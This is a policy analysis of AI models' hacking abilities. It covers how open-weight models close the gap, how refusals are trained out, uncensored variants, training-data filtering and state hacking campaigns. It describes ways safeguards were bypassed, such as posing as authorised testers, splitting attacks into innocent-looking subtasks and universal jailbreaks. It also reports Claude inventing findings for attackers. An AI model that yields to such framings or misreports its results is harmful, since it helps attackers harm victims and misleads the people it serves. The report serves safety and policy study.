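Long attacks magnify small differences in skill. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has to get each one right. A model that succeeds at 98% of the steps completes the whole attack about 52% of the time, and one that succeeds at 95% completes it only 19% of the time, though the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. A failed step doesn't always end a real attack, because a model can often go back and try again. But that takes planning and persistence, which narrow tasks hardly test. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of what it was doing over a long task.

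Some tests have become too easy to separate the leading models. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in Z.ai's tests, slightly above the 83.8% that Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored when it came out earlier in the year. Taken alone, that result would mean no lag. Irregular's scenarios, three of which GLM-5.3 could complete, leave far more room to tell strong models apart.

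A token limit can disadvantage a model that is still making progress when it reaches the limit. AISI checked this for its narrow tasks by raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and using its full set of 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. The effect on the ranges is less clear, because every model gets the same 100 million tokens, while an attacker is more likely to have a limit in dollars. The $85 for one Opus run would buy about 185 million tokens from GLM-5.2 and about 7 billion from V4-Pro.

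A model's score also depends on the software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the results, and may prompt it to continue when it stops. CAISI rewrote ExploitBench to run in its own testing system and turned on a feature that prompts the model to continue. It scored GLM-5.2 at 21% in its report of 8 July and at 24% in its assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later. Three points matter little when the leader is at 57%, but the difference is as large as the gap between Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 and CAISI's score for Mythos Preview.

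Testers may also fail to draw out a model's full ability, which researchers call under-elicitation. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics benchmarks when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. A determined attacker would make that effort and could also train the model further.

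A model's memory of the code it is tested on causes an error in the opposite direction. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which makes a planted flaw easier to spot. Sometimes this memory gave the model its first clue, and sometimes it only supported what the model had already found. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory inflates the scores of both open and closed models, and it is hard to say how much it distorts the measured lag.

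Benchmarks whose questions are public seem to understate how far open-weight models trail. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks covering many abilities, found a lag of roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that pattern. The model scored 75% to Mythos Preview's 90% on a public test of software engineering, but 42% to 80% on a private test that CAISI wrote. ExploitBench is also public, so the finding that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up would be stronger if a private test of exploit-building confirmed it.

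Counting from release dates also biases the measured lag, because developers have their models for some time before announcing them. If a leading company holds a finished model for two extra months, the measured lag shrinks by two months even though open-weight developers have not improved. This could explain some of the narrowing, since the leading companies now spend longer on safety work before a release.

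### What closes the gap

The best evidence on how open-weight developers catch up comes from Z.ai. The company says post-training alone accounts for the improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Post-training is further training of an existing base model, which in this case has 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek. Axios reported that it included practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments. In the two months between the two announcements, the model went from about the level of Opus 4.6 to nearly that of Mythos Preview at building exploits.

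Exploit-building suits this kind of training because a computer can check whether an exploit runs the attacker's code. A developer can therefore let the model try thousands of times and reward the attempts that work. This makes the skill harder to control by watching for giant new training runs. The base model was already public in June, so in principle anyone with enough computing power and a good set of practice tasks could have trained GLM-5.2 for the same skill, though few groups outside the large developers have both.

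American officials and companies have focused more on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House accused foreign developers of unauthorised distillation campaigns. It said that the resulting models appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently true, and gave the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, as a counterexample.

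The two sides disagree less than it seems. Lebovic's argument is about whether a distilled model has to be worse, so it would hold even if Z.ai had copied a great deal. GLM-5.2's poor results on CAISI's private software test give the memorandum some support. The cyber results give it less, because GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on both AISI's narrow tasks and CAISI's benchmarks.

If distillation were the main way to catch up, withholding a model would both keep it from attackers and deprive other developers of the outputs they need. GLM-5.3 casts doubt on whether withholding holds rivals back in this way. Z.ai came close to matching Mythos Preview at exploits even though Anthropic had restricted access to it. Z.ai could have learned from public American models, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, but those scored well below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench even with their outer safeguards off, and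 the public versions had the safeguards on.

Distillation may well have helped Z.ai with general programming and reasoning, which exploit-building depends on. The final improvement in exploit-building probably came mostly from practice, as Z.ai says, although a company accused of copying has a reason to say so. If so, restricting access to a model does little to stop a rival from catching up when it already has a good base model and a way to check whether an exploit works.

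## What happens to safeguards when model weights are published

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up every safeguard that depends on controlling access to the model. It can no longer monitor or filter requests, ban a user or withdraw the model. The published model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but anyone who has the weights can train them out. Gaps in the model's knowledge are the most lasting safeguard, because a user must teach the model what it lacks.

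### Controls that stay with the developer

A developer that runs a closed model can keep repairing its safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety research organisation Far.ai got past the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work on almost any subject. Until they are fixed, such weaknesses can make a closed model as useful to an attacker as an open one. But xAI and Google can block a jailbreak once they learn of it and close the accounts of people who used it. Z.ai can do the same on its own hosted service, but it can't make anyone who has already downloaded GLM-5.3 install a fix.

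Deleting a model from a website doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by an AI security company, describes an account that had published 936 repackaged models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The account has since disappeared from the site, but copies of its models still circulate. AISI warned this summer that the growing cyber capabilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reported.

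A licence still applies after the weights are published, but it does little to stop people who are willing to break it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 web applications built on uncensored models and found that the applications broke the licence terms of at least a quarter of the open models they used.

Whoever runs a published model takes over the controls that the developer gave up. GLM-5.3's 700 billion parameters need about 350 gigabytes of memory even when compressed to half a byte each. That is far more than a home computer has, so most people who want to use the model will rent access from a hosting company. The company can see their requests and could filter them, keep records or close accounts. Mistral, a French developer, has published a small screening model called Shieldstral that would help a host filter requests. But an attacker can look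 for a host without these controls, or rent servers and run the model privately.

### How much a trained refusal is worth

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a copy of the model to comply with unsafe requests, to test how easily its refusals could be removed (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The copy's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to Lawfare, research from May 2026 found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models is quick and easy.

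Open-weight models often have few safeguards against hacking to remove. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates models, gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking tasks, and the model refused none of them, The Next Web reported. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the same benchmark on it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits in the British and American institutes' tests, according to TechInformed. gpt-oss refused none of Wallace and colleagues' hacking tests, even before OpenAI altered it. Those tests were competition puzzles and simulated networks, which look like legitimate exercises, so the model might still have refused a request to attack a real hospital. GLM-5.3 does refuse some requests, but simple tricks usually get past its safeguards. An attacker may therefore not need a copy altered to remove the safeguards.

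Some researchers have tried to make safeguards tamper-resistant, meaning they survive further training, but the results up to 2025 were mostly poor. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier attempts and found that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid them. (A step is one small adjustment of the model's parameters.) They also tested "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. It wore off rapidly even when they retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that adapts a model for a legitimate purpose could therefore disable such a safeguard accidentally.

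Safeguards for open-weight models were still immature in November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that it is far too early to dismiss research on such safeguards, though they acknowledge that critics say the methods weaken useful abilities or are easy to get around.

### Who makes uncensored variants, and who downloads them

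An uncensored variant is a copy of an open-weight model altered so that it no longer refuses requests. 10a Labs found 3,471 original variants on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. At least 1,055 accounts made the original variants, and 61% of them made only one. Production of the compressed copies is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52%. The largest of the three describes itself as a team and takes requests from the public.

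For most of the period, hobbyists and small groups published about 89 new uncensored models a month. In late 2025 a tool appeared that automates the removal of safeguards, and the figure rose to about 338 a month.

Of the variants and copies that 10a Labs counted, 57% descend from Western models, most often Meta's Llama, and 38% from Chinese ones, mainly Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese share of new entries was 1% at the start of 2024 and has been around half since the spring of 2025. 10a Labs attributes the increase to Qwen's popularity and sees no deliberate turn towards Chinese models.

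Most of this activity involves models much weaker than the ones that worry governments. About 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, roughly a hundredth of the size of GLM-5.3 and small enough to run on a laptop or gaming computer. The count also ends before Z.ai published GLM-5.2, so it can't show how quickly uncensored copies of the strongest hacking models appear.

Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The audience for deliberately altered copies is much smaller than that total, because they counted any model without proper safeguards, including ordinary base models that nobody had altered. One of these, Mistral-7B, accounts for almost 20 million downloads. The ten most downloaded models account for nearly half the total, and most of them are general-purpose. Only about 8% of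 the 11,598 models had more than 10,000 downloads. However, Lin and colleagues also found that a third of the models had spread to other hosting sites.

It is also unclear how much skill a model loses when somebody alters it. Lin and colleagues gave harmful prompts to a sample of the models. The uncensored ones complied with 89% of requests for malware, compared with 30% for ordinary open models. Other AI models graded the answers by how harmful they looked, but nobody checked whether the malware worked. The best evidence on lost skill comes from OpenAI, whose altered version of gpt-oss lost almost nothing on general benchmarks. But OpenAI has better training methods than a hobbyist, so the copies in circulation may have lost more.

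### Criminal chatbots and permissive hosts

Criminals also sell chatbots that they advertise as unrestricted, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Many of these products are wrappers, ordinary software that passes the customer's requests to an existing model instead of one trained specially for crime. WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J-6B, a small model that anyone could download. An earlier study that Lin and colleagues cite examined 212 malicious services and identified only eight underlying models.

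Of the 52 web applications that Lin and colleagues traced, 71% also offered models with ordinary safeguards or closed models such as GPT-4o. Most of the 52 sold erotic role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. They include 257 cybersecurity tools and nine programs made specifically to generate malware. The company describes these as conventional applications whose makers added instructions, tools and an interface to an existing model. It used an AI model to classify all 1,643 applications, and a quarter were classed as explicitly malicious, but no human checked the results.

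A buyer of such a chatbot is therefore paying mostly for convenience. On underground forums, experienced users already show newcomers how to build their own substitutes for WormGPT. The product is no better at hacking than the model it runs on, but the seller can replace that model whenever a stronger one comes out. Developers also value convenience. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, powers 30% of the applications on GitHub, largely because a popular program for running models installs it with a single command.

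Some hosting companies openly sell access to uncensored models. Venice.ai offers 144 models, including well-known closed ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and commissioned an uncensored variant from Dolphin's creator. The variant reportedly refuses 2.2% of requests. Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens for another uncensored model. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use Venice's service or its commissioned model, including at least one WormGPT clone. Venice could filter requests but advertises that it doesn't. It also published its variant, and other people made 73 repackaged copies that would remain available if Venice closed.

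### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights keeps full control of the model until release. It can delay the release, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, or test how dangerous the model becomes when retrained. It can also limit what the model learns, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest example of a developer limiting what a model learns about hacking.

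Before introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and practice environments while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). To measure the effect, Moonshot trained a similar version with that material left in and ran both on its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results alongside those of two other open models.

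| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but this effect was small compared with the model's overall progress. K3.1 Pro gained 48 percentage points over K3 with the filtering and would have gained 57 without it. On CAISI's 400-point scale, the filtering lowered the model's score by about 140 points and left it about 370 ahead of K3.

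An attacker could make up much of the difference by trying again. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 81% of the time would succeed at least once in two attempts 96% of the time, more often than the unfiltered version does in one. But the filtered model probably fails some tasks every time, so a second attempt would help less than this.

DeepSeek's model further limits the benefit of Moonshot's filtering. Attackers can download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scores 85.7% on this test, the highest of any open model. The unfiltered version of Moonshot's model, which Moonshot did not publish, scored 90.5%. Filtering therefore lowered the score of Moonshot's model by 9.5 percentage points, but lowered the best score available to attackers by only 4.8.

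Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. It also argued that open models improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Its aim was only to avoid making freely available models better at hacking than they already were, and it succeeded on its own test. K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model if Moonshot had not made the cuts. A developer that follows this rule can publish a stronger hacking model each time a rival does.

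Nobody appears to have published a test of how far further training would restore the lost skill. Outsiders can retrain the released model but have no unfiltered version to compare it with. There is some reason to think the loss would be easy to reverse. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, the filtering came after the model had learned most of what it knows about computers, and mainly removed practice. Somebody with enough computing power could supply that practice, much as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

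### Filtering biology from the start

Filtering has worked much better in biology. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about subjects related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A program searched every document for words from a blocklist. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped every document that contained at least two of those words, about 8% of the main training data. In another version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

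The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the removed subjects, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers then trained them on about 300 million tokens of text about those subjects. The filtering still gave substantial protection after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as the best earlier safeguards had lasted.

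O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of retraining is not very much. Each of their runs took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands. The researchers expect a shortage of good training material to be the bigger obstacle. The material they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and it was a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

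A filtered model still answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the models resisted an attack that combined retraining with supplied text. In a closed model, the ability to use supplied text could be useful, because a developer could train the model without the dangerous knowledge and let only trusted users connect it to a database that contains that knowledge.

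How much a developer removes from the training data seems to matter a great deal. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training and also filtered out the most hazardous material. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way.

### Why hacking is harder to filter

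O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge that appears in only a small part of the training data, such as how a particular virus mutates, but works badly on general tendencies, which a model can pick up from almost anything. This would explain why their filtering worked when other researchers had got poor results from filtering toxic text.

Much of hacking skill comes from ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw in a browser, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program uses memory, write a test, see why it failed and try again. Programmers do all of this when they fix bugs. A developer could remove articles about attack methods and collections of exploits from the training data, but removing debugging as well would ruin the model as a programmer. Moonshot kept the general coding skills, and the published model still solved four-fifths of the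 exploit tasks.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it. This gap is also wider in hacking, because a hacking agent gets much of its information that way. It can usually read the code it is attacking, and it can look up the manuals.

Training material is also cheaper for hacking than for biology. Restoring a model's missing knowledge of biology requires experts to write or check the material. A computer can check exploits, and hacking competitions have produced many free exercises. Wallace and colleagues collected 264 of them to train gpt-oss.

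Their results complicate the argument, because the training barely helped. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, and used OpenAI's own methods to make gpt-oss as good at hacking as they could. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose so little that the change could have been chance, and it stayed below that of o3, a closed OpenAI model. In the simulated networks, it solved nothing without hints. They also gave it web access, but browsing found something useful only 4% of the time. None of the other methods they tried added more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" cyber risk. At that level, a model significantly increases existing routes to severe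 harm.

Most of the time, gpt-oss failed because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches too soon, not because it lacked hacking knowledge. These weaknesses affect long computer tasks of any kind, and developers have since worked hard to fix them because customers want models that can finish a day's programming. A year after gpt-oss, GLM-5.3 became much better at building exploits through post-training alone. Hacking practice probably adds little until a model can stay on task, and then it adds a great deal.

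If that is right, the gpt-oss result no longer shows how much retraining can do, though the method is still good. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. A developer that relies on filtering now needs such a test more than OpenAI did in 2025, because the better a model is at general programming, the easier it is for someone else to restore the missing hacking skill.

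## States as attackers, customers and builders of models

Retraining a published model takes skill and computing power, and few attackers have as much of either as a large government. Many governments also run hacking operations openly, including the United States through its military Cyber Command and Britain through its National Cyber Force. In March 2026 a senior FBI official said the bureau uses AI to find weaknesses, exploit them and move through suspects' networks, according to Intelligibberish's *FBI Confirms Using AI for Hacking Operations* (2026). One objective of the FBI's cyber strategy is to expand its operations with AI.

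A developer that refuses to help make biological weapons never has to turn away a lawful customer, because no government can lawfully order them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which nearly every state has joined, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring these weapons in any circumstances. Members also may not help others do so, and must prevent it on their own territory. The treaty allows work on dangerous organisms for protective and other peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines.

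No comparable treaty bans cyber weapons or peacetime spying by computer. Most states accept that the UN Charter's ban on the use of force covers the most destructive cyber operations, and that in wartime they may not attack civilian targets. In 2015, UN members also endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. Within these limits, governments mostly set their own rules. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, exempts lawfully authorised work by the country's own police and intelligence agencies. A Chinese officer who breaks into an American agency's email may likewise be doing authorised work for China while committing a crime under American law.

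### Espionage through a restricted model

A government can try to trick a restricted model into helping. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming tool, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers broke into a handful of them.

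The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also built software that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

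Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That figure excludes building the software and choosing the targets, which people did. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic later found that the attackers had used about as many techniques as medium-risk hackers do, but the campaign stood out because an AI agent coordinated the techniques.

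Anthropic eventually detected the attack because of its persistence. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. But the bans came after the successful break-ins and could not stop the group from using another model.

Other attackers have since used restricted and open-weight models together. In June 2026 the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held attack scripts and stolen source code, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). The operators had used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro to rework exploits, find ways around defences and write fake login pages. They broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan. They could have kept using DeepSeek even if Anthropic had closed their accounts.

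A state can also steal access to AI models. Amazon reported in November that several groups with Chinese links were stealing the credentials companies use to reach models, then using those models to hunt for more credentials. Checking customers' identities does little to stop this, because the attacker logs in as a customer.

Stealing the weights would be worse, because the thief would get the model without its filters or monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI are at or just below level 3 of 5 on a security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Level 3 is meant to withstand attacks by organised criminals and insiders, and levels 4 and 5 attacks by the most capable states. Anthropic replied that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's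 systems, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

### Intrusions with freely available tools

On 12 August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described an AI-driven attack in July on an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Taiwan's digital ministry then confirmed that hackers had used both manual work and AI agents to attack government agencies in July, and said the agencies had dealt with the attack (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*).

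Dream found about 1,400 of the attackers' working files, which show that as many as eight AI agents worked at once, in 12 waves over roughly four days. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. The agents also scanned a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses. Between attacks, the system searched vulnerability databases and published research for techniques suited to its targets.

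CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the hackers ran the agents with two free frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw, and got past the models' safeguards by calling the work authorised testing. The frameworks coordinate agents but need a model to run them, and CyberScoop says the models were open-source too. Dream stressed that a system this effective takes careful tuning, so a novice could not have downloaded the same tools and repeated the attack.

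The attack used fairly ordinary methods. A security specialist quoted in TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* said that every confirmed way in relied on a familiar kind of mistake, such as passwords built from employee numbers or a service that accepted login tokens without checking their signatures. The agents also looked for unknown flaws, but none they reported led to a working exploit on the live systems.

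The evidence that China was responsible is suggestive but weak. The operators' notes were in Simplified Chinese, the standard script of mainland China, and the targets would interest the Chinese government. Dream did not name a group, and Taiwan said only that the attack came from overseas. A contractor or an independent hacker could have left the same traces.

Security companies have since linked a similar tool, Artex, more firmly to state hackers. A Chinese engineer published it on 26 July as software for authorised security testing, and attackers were misusing it by August, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). A user gives Artex a target and connects it to a model of their choice. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists Chinese groups such as Salt Typhoon and North Korean groups such as Onyx Sleet among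 Artex's users and says the groups use it to speed up work they were already doing.

The gain in scale is large. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *ARTEX* that the Chinese spying group Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The security firm CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine of them and continued working inside. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that Storm-0940, another group aligned with the Chinese government, sometimes gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation, although most of its attempts failed.

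By December, American officials believed that hackers tied to China had most likely used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems, according to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026). It was unclear how serious the breaches were. China routinely denies such accusations.

Artex can run on Claude or GPT, but attackers mostly connect it to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI attributed this to the models' ability, low cost and lack of visible guardrails when a user describes the work as security testing. The American developers' safeguards may therefore be pushing attackers towards other models, though price alone could explain much of the choice. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*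 (2026) found that Vapor Panda used another commercial model as well as DeepSeek.

These campaigns needed little of what Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding. Artex typically bombards a target with exploits for known flaws that the target hasn't patched. A cheap model that can use existing tools and keep going is enough for this, even if it can't break a fully updated browser.

A stronger model might matter more for quiet spying. Kang Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. Artex has so far had nearly the opposite effect on detection, because it sends large bursts of unusual traffic and by default doesn't hide them. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that builds offensive cyber tools, says Artex's users give up stealth and depth for speed. That may suit a thief who needs one afternoon inside a network, but probably not an intelligence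 service that wants to stay there for years.

### Models built for armies and spies

Governments rarely describe their own hacking models, so little is known about them. The best-documented military models are adaptations of commercial or open-weight ones. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama into ChatBIT, a model for military intelligence and decision-making. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not enforce this on a copy in China. ChatBIT answered questions and was not a hacking system.

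Anthropic introduced Claude Gov for American national security agencies in June 2025. The company said these models refused less when working with classified material. A government may therefore be able to get a more permissive model by asking a developer, without building or stealing one.

Evidence of a state-built model for offensive hacking is much weaker. TechRadar mentions that the Chinese security company 360 unveiled a model billed as "China's version of Mythos", alongside a system for automating cyber defence. The label doesn't show that the model is as good as Mythos or that the Chinese state uses it to attack anyone.

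A government with its own hackers would not need to train a model from scratch. It could secretly post-train a public one, as Z.ai did openly with GLM-5.2, and use the exploits its agencies have collected over many years as practice material. It would need good engineers and a lot of computing power, but far less than a developer needs to create a leading model.

### What governments ask of developers

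The US government has asked developers to sell it models and to let it decide how to use them. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it pressed developers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department.

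Neither of Anthropic's exceptions concerned hacking. When the company first relaxed its usage policy for selected government agencies, in 2024, it had let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence but still prohibited malicious cyber operations. That wording leaves room for dispute, because a government would not normally call its own authorised operations malicious.

OpenAI's August ban on using its security models for offensive operations was clearer. Under it, an agency could use the models to test its own network but not to break into a foreign ministry. A separate contract could set different terms, and outsiders would have trouble finding out, especially if the work was classified.

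The testing bodies AISI and CAISI are the clearest public examples of government bodies with access to restricted cyber models. The US government also helps review applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, which gives it influence over who else gets access. None of this shows that an agency has used a restricted model in a real attack, and it is unclear from the FBI official's remarks whether the bureau's AI tools came from a developer with such restrictions.

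### Will states build their own anyway?

Some people argue that restraint is pointless because states will build whatever developers refuse to supply. This argument is most convincing for the United States and China, which both have skilled hackers, ample computing power and companies that build strong models. A developer's refusal would at most delay either government and make it spend more.

But a delay can matter even to a capable state. If Chinese agencies have nothing better than their country's published models, they face the same lag of roughly four to seven months. The operations that security companies have caught are consistent with this, since they used DeepSeek and freely available software. These operations are a biased sample, though, because an agency with a better model would probably save it for important targets and take more care to avoid detection.

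A state can also be good at hacking without being able to build a leading model. North Korea has very capable hackers but no AI company near the frontier, so it depends on models that others make. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) describes North Korean groups expanding their use of AI to work faster. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) reports that three of them already use it throughout their operations, though people still direct the work. In a matter of minutes, one group, Onyx Sleet, created dozens of the files it used to lure victims.

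Iran may be in a similar position. AI Safety Newsletter's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* reports that Iranian hackers are suspected of using AI against infrastructure in the United States and Britain. Contractors and other proxies, who work for a state without all its resources, also have to use what they can buy, steal or download. The FBI warned that Artex lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once.

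A decision to publish a model matters much more for these attackers than for China or the United States. They can write lures and exploit old flaws without a restricted model, so withholding one does little to prevent either. But withholding a model can keep a weaker state from getting skills that no public model has. Until GLM-5.3 came out, one such skill was building browser exploits from start to finish, and a state without it had to hire scarce specialists or buy exploits from a broker. The restricted models are still better at harder tasks, such as breaking into AISI's Zero Energy network.

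The argument is roughly right about the two strongest states and mostly wrong about the rest, as long as the restricted models stay ahead of the public ones. It also doesn't account for some states being more dangerous than others. A developer might reasonably worry more about North Korea stealing from banks, or a proxy group attacking a hospital, than about a large power giving its well-staffed spy agency one more tool.

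### Refusing the public while serving a government

A critic can object that a developer observes no taboo on hacking if it refuses to help the public hack but sells that help to its own government. By the standard of biological weapons, the critic is right. The Biological Weapons Convention binds governments first, so a laboratory that made anthrax weapons only for its own army would be helping its government break the treaty, and refusing other customers would not count as restraint.

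Defenders of the practice reply that lawful state use is a different question. Police can enter a home with a warrant, and few people think this makes the law against burglary insincere. A developer can likewise hold that only people who answer to courts and legislatures should have hacking tools. The FBI's hacking of suspects fits this defence fairly well when a judge has authorised it.

The targets of foreign espionage usually have no say in the law that permits it, and no court in their own country has approved it. Because intelligence agencies work in secret, a developer that supplies one may be unable to check whether a particular operation was lawful. It would then have to trust the agency, even though it vets other customers to avoid relying on trust.

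A developer could largely answer the charge of inconsistency by limiting government users to defence, as OpenAI's August terms did, because it would then be refusing offensive help to states as well as to strangers. The Department of Defense's demand for any lawful use conflicts with such a limit, because lawful use can include offensive operations.

If developers accept that demand, their restraint is closer to an arms-export rule than to a taboo, because it allows some people to have the capability and controls who they are. Such a rule could still keep exploit-writing models away from criminals and weaker states. But American companies would have no principled objection to a Chinese developer that denied the capability to the public and supplied it to China's intelligence service.

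## Whether restraint slows attackers down

Keeping exploit-writing models away from criminals is worthwhile only if it makes their attacks harder. Friction is the extra time, skill, money and risk of detection that developers' restraint imposes on an attacker. It can be useful even when it stops nobody, because a criminal who spends an afternoon trying to get past a model's refusals, or a week learning to run one on rented servers, has less time to attack victims. The earlier example of an attacker choosing between two models considered only money and the chance of success, but real criminals also care about their time and about getting caught.

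### A novice with a stolen copy of Claude

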